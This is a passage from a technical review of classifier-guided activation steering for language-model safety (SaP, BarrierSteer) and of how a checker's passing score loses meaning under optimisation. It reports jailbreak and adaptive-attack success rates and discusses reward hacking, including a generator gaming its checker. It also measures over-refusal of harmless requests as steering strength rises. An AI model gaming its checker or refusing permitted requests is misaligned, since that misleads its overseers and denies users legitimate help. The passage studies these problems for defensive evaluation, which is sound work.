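Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, and kept the best of ten steered replies. The steering classifier found the intended attribute in 73.3% of the replies, while classifiers trained on other data found it in 49.5%. The selection step alone would have produced some of this gap. Madotto and colleagues considered PPLM too slow for live conversation, so they trained small add-on modules on its output. The classifiers trained on other data found the attribute in 70.0% of the replies generated with these modules.

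### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of fluency, but Dathathri and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned its use for open-ended text, and their own results support these doubts. In the sentiment test, gradient steering lowered the human fluency rating by 0.75 points, yet perplexity improved slightly. The opposite happened with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive text. Its perplexity was 217, about five times that of the unsteered model, but people rated its fluency at 3.31.

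Perplexity is an especially unreliable measure of fluency for detoxified text. After an abusive prompt, the language model used to measure it may assign high probability to more abuse, so a polite continuation can have high perplexity even if it reads well. Repetition can lower perplexity, because a word that has already appeared twenty times in a row is easy to predict. Perplexity is still a quick way to detect that something has changed a great deal, but a small change in it is weak evidence that steering has preserved fluency.

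### SaP: moving the state into a learned safe region

PPLM adjusts the hidden state at every token, even when the text already has the wanted attribute. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) instead treats the classifier's boundary as a constraint and leaves states that are already safe unchanged. Its method, SaP, converts the hidden state at one layer into 16,384 features and learns a set of flat boundaries in that feature space. A state counts as safe only if it is on the right side of every boundary, so the safe region is a polytope, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a polygon.

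When a state is outside the region, SaP looks for the closest state inside it:

minimise |h* − h| over all states h* that satisfy every boundary

Here h is the original state and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to its numbers. SaP approximates the solution by taking 100 gradient steps on the distance plus a penalty for each violated boundary. The penalty can also reward moving deeper into the region. For Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, Chen and colleagues weighted this reward at 5,000 and violations at 10, so SaP pushes that model's states well past the boundary instead of just projecting them onto it.

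Chen and colleagues also tested a query-only use of the same classifier, in which the system replaced each flagged token with "Sorry". The table gives the average share of adversarial prompts that got a harmful reply across nine kinds of attack, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Harmful, no defence | Harmful, steering | Harmful, rejection | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, steering | MMLU, rejection |
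|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |

Rejection stopped slightly more attacks than steering on every model, but on Ministral-8B it cut MMLU accuracy almost to the level of guessing. This is good evidence that false alarms do less damage under steering, an advantage that has little to do with reaching rare outputs. Rejection ruins the answer when the classifier raises a false alarm, but the generator can often still answer correctly after steering because only one hidden state has changed slightly.

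Token-by-token rejection is a strict form of query-only use, though. If a classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each token, it will flag at least one token in 63% of harmless 100-token replies. Checking only the finished reply, or drafting again after a rejection, would probably reduce accuracy much less, but the comparison included neither.

A second comparison supports the earlier theoretical point that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its gradients. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network as the safety classifier and steered with it in the same way. On Ministral-8B, it was more accurate than the polytope (92.9% against 90.8%), but an average of about 41% of replies were harmful under steering. For three of the nine kinds of attack, the average rate was higher than with no defence. The settings may have favoured the polytope,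 so this doesn't show that neural networks are generally bad for steering.

Chen and colleagues also observed that steering with SaP made the output incoherent under many attacks, especially on Ministral-8B. An incoherent reply is unlikely to count as harmful, so SaP's low rates of harmful replies don't distinguish good refusals from incoherent text.

Tran and colleagues later retested SaP using separate sets of harmful behaviours for training and testing. SaP lowered the harmful-reply rate on Ministral-8B from 51.2% to 23.9%, but on Llama2-7B the rate was 6.9% with SaP and 6.1% without it. They attribute the difference from the original results to their stricter split, which suggests that SaP's learned region did not generalise well to kinds of harm absent from its training data.

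### BarrierSteer

Tran and colleagues replace SaP's flat boundaries with small neural networks and its 100 gradient steps with a formula. In their method, BarrierSteer, each network gives the hidden state a score b, which should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. In the training data, every token gets the label of its whole reply, so the harmless opening words of an unsafe reply are labeled unsafe, which could teach the classifier to raise false alarms.

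The method borrows the idea of a barrier function from control theory, where engineers use it to keep a robot or vehicle within safe limits. The rule is

rate of change of b ≥ −α · b

where α is the steering strength. Inside the safe region b is positive, so it may fall, but only slowly as the state nears the boundary. Outside the region b is negative, and the rule requires the score to rise.

To apply the rule to text, Tran and colleagues treat the hidden states at successive tokens as positions of a moving object. Let u₀ be the movement from the previous state to the current one, and let g be the gradient of b at the current state. If the current state is unsafe, BarrierSteer replaces u₀ with the closest movement u that satisfies the rule:

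minimise |u − u₀|² subject to g · u + α · b ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints. With one constraint, its solution is to add the following vector to the current state:

g × max(0, −α · b − g · u₀) / |g|²

The size of the correction depends on how far the state is outside the region and on how much the last movement lowered the score. The paper's printed solution takes the positive part where the derivation needs the negative part, so it would leave unsafe states uncorrected. This is probably a notation error, since the method did change the replies.

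In the circle example, suppose the state has moved from (0.5, 0), which is safe, to (2, 0), which is unsafe. At α = 0.1, the method requires a movement of −0.075 along the first coordinate instead of +1.5, so the corrected state is (0.425, 0), back inside the circle. If the previous state was already unsafe, at (1.8, 0), the corrected state is (1.725, 0) at α = 0.1 and (1.05, 0) at α = 1, both still outside the circle. BarrierSteer is therefore good at cancelling a sudden move out of the safe region, but it can take several tokens to recover from an unsafe state.

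Tran and colleagues prove that each correction keeps a state safe if it is already inside the learned region, and otherwise shrinks the violation to at most e^(−α) times its previous size. At α = 0.01, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per token. The proof also makes the strong assumption that the hidden state moves smoothly enough between tokens for a straight-line approximation, although one new word can change the state a lot.

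More importantly, the guarantee applies to the classifier's safe region, not to the true norm. If the classifier passes a state that leads to harmful text, the method leaves it unchanged. Tran and colleagues state this limit and add that later layers can still produce unsafe text from a state that looks safe at the steered layer.

The formula makes BarrierSteer fast. On Qwen2-1.5B, it added 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP. Generating a full set of test replies took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, 35 without steering and 102 with SaP.

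### Merging several classifiers

A developer may want separate classifiers for different rules, such as one for privacy and one for violence. BarrierSteer merges K scores into one:

B = −(1/κ) · ln(exp(−κ·b₁) + … + exp(−κ·b_K))

The merged score B is never higher than the lowest of the K scores, so a state with B ≥ 0 passes every classifier. A smaller constant κ puts B further below the lowest score, which can reject states that every classifier passes. If two classifiers give scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the state passes both, but B is 0.29 at κ = 10 and −0.30 at κ = 1.

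Tran and colleagues trained 14 neural network classifiers for different categories of harm and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B with new prompts. The rate of harmful replies was 22.8% without steering, 4.7% on average with a single classifier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged. With linear classifiers instead, the merged rate was 2.9%, so the more flexible classifiers steered better here.

The merged result is hard to interpret because it used κ = 0.01. With 14 classifiers, this puts B about 264 (ln 14 / 0.01) below the average of the individual scores, so the method requires a far larger correction than any single classifier would. At κ = 50, the rate of harmful replies was 7.6%, higher than the average for one classifier. Part of the apparent benefit of merging may therefore come from the larger correction.

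Tran and colleagues did not report helpfulness for this test. In another test with four classifiers on Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut MMLU accuracy from 71.0% to 44.3%.

### What stronger steering costs

Tran and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of lost helpfulness. They tested different steering strengths on Qwen2-1.5B, measuring over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests, and mathematical ability with GSM8K. Adaptive attacks are tuned against the defended system, unlike fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence.

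| Steering strength α | Unsafe, fixed attacks | Unsafe, adaptive attacks | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The weakest setting was enough against fixed attacks, and stronger steering only added side effects. Stronger steering did give more protection against adaptive attacks. A strength of 0.01 seems the best compromise on this model. At that setting, BarrierSteer cut unsafe replies under adaptive attack by more than half and hardly changed over-refusal or MMLU scores.

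GSM8K accuracy fell by almost half even at the weakest setting, but following the gradient may not be the cause. Accuracy was also between 12% and 13% with SaP, a fixed added direction and directional ablation. Four different interventions are unlikely to do almost exactly the same damage, especially when two of them leave safe states unchanged, so something in how these methods were run on this model may have caused the drop.

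The downsides of steering were small on three other models at the settings Tran and colleagues chose for their main comparison. They give the steering strength as 0.01, but the figures for these models match their results for 0.1. Each cell shows the result without steering, then with it.

| Model | Unsafe, fixed attacks | Unsafe, adaptive attacks | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
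| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |

These results show that gradient steering can protect a model without making it noticeably less useful, but the range of usable strengths can be narrow. Doubling the strength to 0.2 on Ministral-8B raised average over-refusal to 68.3% and cut GSM8K accuracy to 10.3%, with large differences between training runs. A developer would have to tune the strength separately for each model and check several runs.

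Steering gave Gemma-2-9B a perfect result on fixed attacks, but more than half of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. Even that figure overstates the protection, because it came from the best of seven steering strengths and varied by 23 percentage points between runs. At the other six strengths, between 64% and 73% of adaptive attacks succeeded, about the same as with no steering. The good results on Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B suggest that this weakness isn't inherent in the method, but no one could have predicted it from the fixed-attack results.

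The judge was not fully independent either, because Tran and colleagues used the same text classifier to label the training replies and to judge the steered ones. BarrierSteer's networks learned to predict that classifier's labels, including its mistakes, so some replies that it counted as safe may not have been.

### Are the steered states off-manifold?

A common explanation for these drawbacks is that strong steering pushes hidden states off-manifold, outside the range that ordinary text produces. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a state becomes less useful as it moves away from the manifold and builds a mathematical model on that assumption, so the model isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

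Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the idea more directly on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered with fixed directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, so their results apply to a classifier's gradient only by analogy. Adding a vector to a hidden state turns the state towards the vector and changes the state's length, and they separated these two effects.

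Suppose a state starts at right angles to the steering direction, and the system adds enough of that direction to bring the cosine of the angle between them to 0.7. The state becomes 1/√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.4 times as long. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the standard deviation of state length during generation was 11% to 16% of the average, so steering a state of average length this way would make it about 2.5 to 3.6 standard deviations longer than usual. If unusual states cause the damage, restoring the normal length should reduce it.

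At a cosine of 0.7, states restored to their original length gave much higher perplexity than the longer ones. Making the restored states 1.2 times as long cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity here measures how well the steered generator predicts passages written by people, so the dispute over fluency in steered text doesn't apply.

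Aparin and Gaintseva then held the angle and the length fixed and rotated the rest of the state. Perplexity still rose, so steering can do damage even when its strength and the state's length stay the same. Random rotations did the least harm, and rotations towards directions in which states normally vary a lot did the most. A simple off-manifold account would predict the opposite, because random directions mostly lead away from ordinary states.

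Steering may instead do damage by overwriting information that later layers use. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suggest that if the hidden state's length is fixed, a strong push towards one concept leaves less room for everything else, and that a longer state makes room again. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits their results better than distance from the manifold does.

If this is right, steering with a classifier's gradient could fail in two ways. A large push could spoil the text if it moves the state along directions that later layers use. It could also raise the safety score without changing the text, if those layers mostly ignore the directions it follows. In that second case, fluency and accuracy tests would show no problem even though the steering had achieved nothing. Tran and colleagues don't report how far BarrierSteer moves states from their ordinary range, so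 their results can't show which kind of failure matters more.

### Steering only when necessary

Conditional steering tries to limit side effects by leaving most text unsteered. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, applied directional ablation to Gemma-2-9B at every token, which cut GSM8K accuracy from 74.2% to 49.5% and raised over-refusal from 28.0% to 43.2%.

They also tested whether choosing when to intervene could by itself explain BarrierSteer's success. On Gemma-2-9B, they used the same learned classifier to decide when to apply an intervention whose direction and size were fixed.

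| Method | Unsafe replies, fixed attacks |
|---|---|
| No steering | 19.5% |
| Fixed direction, added at every token | 19.0% |
| Fixed direction, added when the classifier fires | 18.2% |
| Directional ablation at every token | 13.6% |
| Directional ablation when the classifier fires | 12.5% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0% |

The gradient clearly added protection beyond what the trigger provided. Conditional ablation still let through nearly two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without steering, while BarrierSteer stopped all of them. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because it tested the added direction at only one strength, and a greater strength might have worked better.

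The trigger didn't reduce the protection from either fixed intervention, which is encouraging for conditional steering. But Tran and colleagues measured only unsafe replies, so this test doesn't show how much accuracy the trigger preserved. They also left out the simplest query-only alternative, refusing whenever the classifier fires. In the SaP experiments, that alternative stopped more attacks than steering did.

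Conditional steering can't entirely prevent over-refusal, because the classifier also fires on harmless text. BarrierSteer intervenes only when a state looks unsafe, and its Qwen2-1.5B test used the same trigger at every strength. Over-refusal still rose from 28.0% to 76.9% as strength increased, so the classifier must have been firing on many harmless requests all along. Those false alarms had little effect at low strength but often led to refusals at high strength.

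KL-then-steer reduces the harm from false alarms rather than their frequency. Developers first train the generator on harmless prompts with a fixed steering vector applied, to keep its word probabilities close, in KL divergence, to those of the original generator without the vector. They then steer the retrained generator. If the training works, the vector should barely change a harmless reply even when the system applies it by mistake.

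The technique would be harder to combine with BarrierSteer because a classifier's gradient changes from state to state, so the training would have to cover many pushes instead of one. The technique also requires retraining the generator, and a developer willing to do that could train it directly on the checker's score.

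## What a passing score means after steering

A checker's passing score is evidence of compliance because compliant outputs pass much more often than violating ones. Steering changes outputs until they pass, so those that still violate the norm pass too, and the score no longer distinguishes them from compliant outputs.

### Filtering and steering with the same checker

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 requests and 100 of its replies violate the true norm. The checker passes 99% of compliant replies and 5% of violating ones. If the system releases only replies that pass, it releases 891 compliant replies and 5 violating ones, so 0.56% of released replies are violations. It withholds the other 104 replies (10.4%), 9 of which are compliant.

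Now suppose the system steers until every reply passes, and that this actually repairs half of the violations without turning any compliant reply into a violation. The system withholds no replies, but 50 of its 1,000 replies, or 5%, are still violations.

Bayes' rule shows what happened to the verdict:

odds of compliance after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of compliant replies / pass rate of violating replies)

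With filtering, the odds that an output complies start at 9 to 1. Compliant outputs pass 99% of the time and violating ones 5%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 19.8, raising them to 178 to 1. With steering, every output passes, so a pass leaves the odds at 19 to 1. They are higher than 9 to 1 because steering repaired some violations. An observer who knew the checker's error rates but not that the system steers would expect 0.56% of passing outputs to be violations, about a ninth of the true 5%.

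Which system is better depends on how bad a violation is. If one released violation is as bad as v withheld replies, the total harm is equivalent to 5v + 104 withheld replies with filtering and 50v with steering. Steering is better when v is below 104/45, or about 2.3. A value that low might suit a rule about tone, but not a rule against individualized medical advice. The threshold changes quickly with the share of violations that steering repairs.

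| Share repaired | Violations among released replies | Steering is cheaper if a violation costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1 withheld replies |
| 50% | 5% | 2.3 withheld replies |
| 80% | 2% | 6.9 withheld replies |
| 90% | 1% | 20.8 withheld replies |
| 95% | 0.5% | any amount |

A repaired share of one half is plausible. GGRO, which steers only at uncertain tokens, cut unsafe replies under attack by about half in its main test, as measured by a held-out checker.

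At 95%, steering releases the same five violations as filtering. A system that steers only rejected replies can't release fewer, because the checker wrongly passes those five and they are never steered.

A query-only system can also avoid withholding replies by redrafting until one passes. If each draft has the same 10% chance of being a violation, 0.56% of released replies are violations, and each request takes 1.12 drafts on average. That is fewer violations than steering would release, unless steering repairs more than 94% of them. Redrafting works much less well if the violations are concentrated in 100 requests, such as jailbreaks, that always produce one, because each new draft has another 5% chance of wrongly passing. With up to four drafts per request, about 19 violations get through, and with no limit all 100 do. The case for steering is therefore much better when some requests almost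 never get a compliant draft.

### What selection preserves

Selection, unlike steering, doesn't change how often replies with a given score comply. Suppose that, for some request, 80% of the generator's ordinary replies with a score of 0.7 comply. Then 80% of best-of-N winners with a score of 0.7 also comply, because best-of-N chooses between replies only by score. It changes how often each score comes up, but a developer who has measured compliance at high scores can still use those measurements.

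Exact sampling from the tilted distribution has the same property, but practical gradient steering does not, because it can produce replies that score 0.7 for reasons that are rare among ordinary replies. In the earlier example with the score a + 10b, best-of-64 and the raw gradient raised the score by the same amount, but best-of-64 improved quality a lot and the raw gradient barely improved it.

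When a second score is used to select among replies that pass the filter, the strength of a pass as evidence of safety depends on N, the number of replies sampled. In the safety-hacking experiment by Wachi and colleagues, a pass became weaker evidence of safety as N grew when one reward model ranked the passing replies, and stronger evidence when another did. With the first reward model, GPT-5 mini's ratings, which penalised unsafe and unresponsive answers, also fell as the reward rose.

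### Goodhart's law and its kinds

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. It is the winner's curse that affects best-of-N. Every imperfect checker is subject to it, but the effect is often mild. If the score is true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, the expected quality is half the score, so an observer can correct for the error by halving the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because this sort of correction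 is possible. The effect becomes serious when very large errors are more common than very high quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and quality can then be negatively correlated among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range in which the score was a good guide. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. For a norm checker, off-manifold outputs are like wind above that limit. Best-of-N can select such outputs only if the generator sometimes produces them, whereas gradient steering can reach them in one long step. Discounting the score for noise doesn't help, because a developer has no ordinary outputs in that region from which to estimate the discount.

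Manheim and Garrabrant argue that selection by a threshold can cause only these two kinds. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and steering is one. Their example is a teacher who raises students' grades directly, without the students learning more. Steering does something similar when it removes the cues that a checker relies on but leaves the prohibited content in place. The boundary is not entirely settled, because Gao and colleagues also apply the causal label to selection, for instance when a reward model favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. They expect the result to look like regressional Goodhart.

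Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming by an agent with its own goals. A gradient has no goals, so an adversarial example found by steering is usually extremal or causal Goodhart, despite its name. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a user writes prompts to defeat the checker, or when the generator itself tries to pass. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their scaling laws might fail for stronger ones. Models are far more capable now, so developers should take that warning seriously.

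The "adversarial" category is useful for testing, although *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to an early version of this classification, objects that it is too broad and refers to agents while the other categories are statistical. A fixed set of requests can measure noise and extremes, but an attacker changes tactics when the defence changes. BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack on Gemma-2-9B, but more than half of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

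Reward damping, HedgeTune and coverage control all limit how hard a system optimises. The remedies below try to get a more trustworthy score instead.

### Held-out checkers

Suppose a second checker, with the same error rates as the first, screens the 1,000 steered replies. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it passes 940.5 of the 950 compliant replies and 2.5 of the 50 violations, on average. Violations then make up 0.27% of the released replies, and the system withholds 5.7%. Both figures are lower than those from filtering with one checker. If the second checker instead passes half of the 50 violations, the violation rate is 2.6%, and if it passes all 50, the rate is 5.0%.

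The developer therefore needs to know how often the second checker passes violations that the first has already passed, and its accuracy on ordinary outputs isn't enough to determine this. A checker that screens replies is also no longer held out, so the developer needs another one to evaluate the complete system.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much shared training matters. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which also determined each model's sample of training text. They then turned each model into five reward models, again varying the seed. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

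The reward models disagreed much more about best-of-N winners. Those built from the same base model as the ranker rated its choices much higher than those built from a different one. This gap persisted in larger models. When two reward models with different base models each picked a winner from the same 16 drafts, they chose different drafts more than half the time.

Shared preference data caused a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated generators trained with reinforcement learning, using both a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the generator moved further from its starting point. A judge that shares the checker's data can therefore miss exploitation.

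A different architecture helps but doesn't guarantee independence. Ye and colleagues tested their image search with five reward models, optimising one and reporting the other four. Four of the five are based on CLIP, and only ImageReward uses a different vision model. Agreement among the CLIP-based models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent models would be.

Checkers can also share a blind spot without an obvious common origin. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs, and the other did not. They tested whether eight existing reward models rated the clean image higher, counting a tie as half right. The best, ImageReward, scored 68%. Three others, an aesthetic predictor and two models of image quality,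 scored between 39% and 51%, no better than guessing. A developer could steer with one of these three models, confirm the result with another and still release malformed images.

Hong and colleagues found these defects in generators they trained by reinforcement learning, which uses the reward models' scores without differentiating them. The drift over thousands of training steps may not carry over to inference, but the findings from the test on pairs do, because they concern the checkers themselves, however they are used. The training results also show that a system can exploit a checker without using its gradient.

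### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble combines the scores of several checkers, in the hope that the others will catch text that one wrongly passes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tilting towards the average of many reward models approaches the result of tilting towards the true reward, provided their errors are unbiased. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. These errors matter more at high steering strengths, since the paper also shows that the loss from using an imperfect reward can grow exponentially with both the error and the strength.

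A little arithmetic shows how soon extra members stop helping. If each checker's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average of n checkers has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

At ρ = 0.5, five checkers cut the variance to 0.6, and no number of checkers can cut it below 0.5.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In best-of-N, a single large reward model chose summaries that beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time, according to the larger reward model. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they had the same origin and 90% when they had different origins. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models.

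The ensembles did not prevent several forms of exploitation during reinforcement learning. Roughly half the replies from a chatbot trained with the ensemble were lists, compared with about 8% of replies in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Every member of the ensemble made the same wrong extrapolation far from its training data, so their agreement did not reveal the error.

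These tests covered selection and training, so an ensemble might or might not help with steering. The gradient of an average score is the average of the checkers' gradients, so errors specific to one checker partly cancel, but errors they share remain. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues did in one version, would also push outputs towards those the checkers agree on, including ones they all get wrong. Each extra checker adds a backward pass at every steering step.

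A checker built for a known blind spot may be more useful than another general one, though it only works for failures that someone has already noticed. Hong and colleagues prompted a vision-language model to detect defects, and it picked the clean image in 80% of their pairs. Training with both an aesthetic reward and an object detector had left the defects in place. Adding the defect checker raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.48 to 0.58, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

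### Flattening the reward surface

Adversarially trained classifiers have better gradients, but retraining a reward model this way is expensive. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the reward model unchanged and replace an image's score with the lowest score nearby:

flattened score of x = lowest c(x′) for any x′ within distance r of x ≈ c(x − r · g/|g|)

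Here g is the gradient of the score at x. The approximation takes one step of length r in the direction that lowers the score fastest and evaluates the score there. False passes confined to a tiny region disappear, because every point in such a region has a low-scoring neighbour.

Flattening can't correct a checker that is steep everywhere. For the score a + 10b, the lowest score within distance r is always 10.05r below the original, so flattening lowers every score by the same amount. The gradient is still (1, 10), and steering with the flattened checker pushes b just as hard. The one-step approximation can also miss very fine ripples in the score, since the step may land on another part of the same ripple.

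Kim and Sim first checked whether sharpness, the drop from the original score to the flattened one, accompanies exploitation. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the gradient of HPSv2, a model of human preference, and scored the images with two other reward models during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with one of these scores and −0.67 with the other. But all the measurements come from a training run, so sharpness and quality may simply have changed together over time.

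They then trained with flattened scores. At each training step, the full method also perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward most. Results for two of the four training procedures they tested show how much the benefit varies.

| Training on HPSv2 | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp, original score | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened in image space only | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
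| AlignProp, full method | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRTune, original score | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| DRTune, flattened in image space only | 35.09 | 21.83 | 0.878 |
| DRTune, full method | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

PickScore and ImageReward were not used in training. With AlignProp, both rose a lot, but so did HPSv2, which suggests that flattening improved the optimisation as well as reducing exploitation. With DRTune, PickScore hardly changed. (One of the paper's tables lists DRTune's final ImageReward score as 1.452, but the text and another table give 0.903.) A human comparison supported the method, though it had only 17 raters. Flattening did not reliably keep images close to the original generator's. The FID between the two sets fell from 76.4 to 48.7 with the ReFL procedure but rose from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune.

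The image-space step could also be used when steering at inference, because it needs only the checker's gradient. The system would compute the gradient, step back by r, compute the gradient again at that point and use the second gradient to steer. This would take an extra backward pass. The weight perturbation applies only to training, because steering doesn't change the generator's weights.

It is hard to predict how well this would work. Narrow false passes may matter more in steering than in training, because steering can exploit an error that affects just one image, while training has to raise the score across many. Flattening might therefore help more in steering. But Kim and Sim tuned the distance r on finished images, and the best r for a half-finished image could be quite different.

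### What a developer should report

None of these remedies makes the steered score sufficient on its own. A useful evaluation of a steered system would include five measurements.

| Measurement | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Score | The steering checker's average score and pass rate |
| Held-out score | A checker with different training data and a different original model, which took no part in steering or selection |
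| Human judgement | Raters apply the true norm without seeing any scores |
| Over-refusal | The share of harmless requests that the system refuses |
| Distance from the unsteered generator | KL divergence for text where it can be measured, or FID against the generator's own images |

The developer should report each measure at several steering strengths, including zero, and for best-of-N with the same computing time. Testing only one strength can miss the point where the held-out score or human ratings start to fall while the steering checker's score keeps rising. It can also miss a jump in over-refusal, like the one BarrierSteer caused on Qwen2-1.5B.

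Human raters need to judge a fairly large sample when violations are rare. If they find no violations in 300 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above the 0.56% that filtering achieved, they would need to find no violations in about 535 replies. Raters should also judge some replies on which the steering checker and the held-out checker disagree, with those results reported separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

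For distance, Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide a useful reference curve. They prove that exact tilting at strength s raises the average score by

(KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q)) / s

In the tablet example at s = 3, the two divergences are 0.93 and 0.97 nats, which gives a rise of 0.63, from 0.20 to 0.83. A developer can estimate the whole curve by weighting each ordinary draft by exp(s × score). At high strengths a few drafts dominate the estimate, so the sample has to be large.

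No method can gain more score than the curve shows for the same KL(q ‖ p). If a steered system appears above the curve, there is a measurement error, perhaps because the reported divergence is per token instead of for the whole reply. A system far below the curve has moved the generator further than it needed to for its score. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the curve, while three common training methods fell well short. The curve concerns only the checker's score, so a system on it can still produce false passes.

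The developer should also choose the steering strength on one set of requests and report results on another. If the same requests are used for both, the result at the best strength can overstate the protection, as it did for BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B. The reported tests should include adaptive attacks if users have a reason to defeat the checker.
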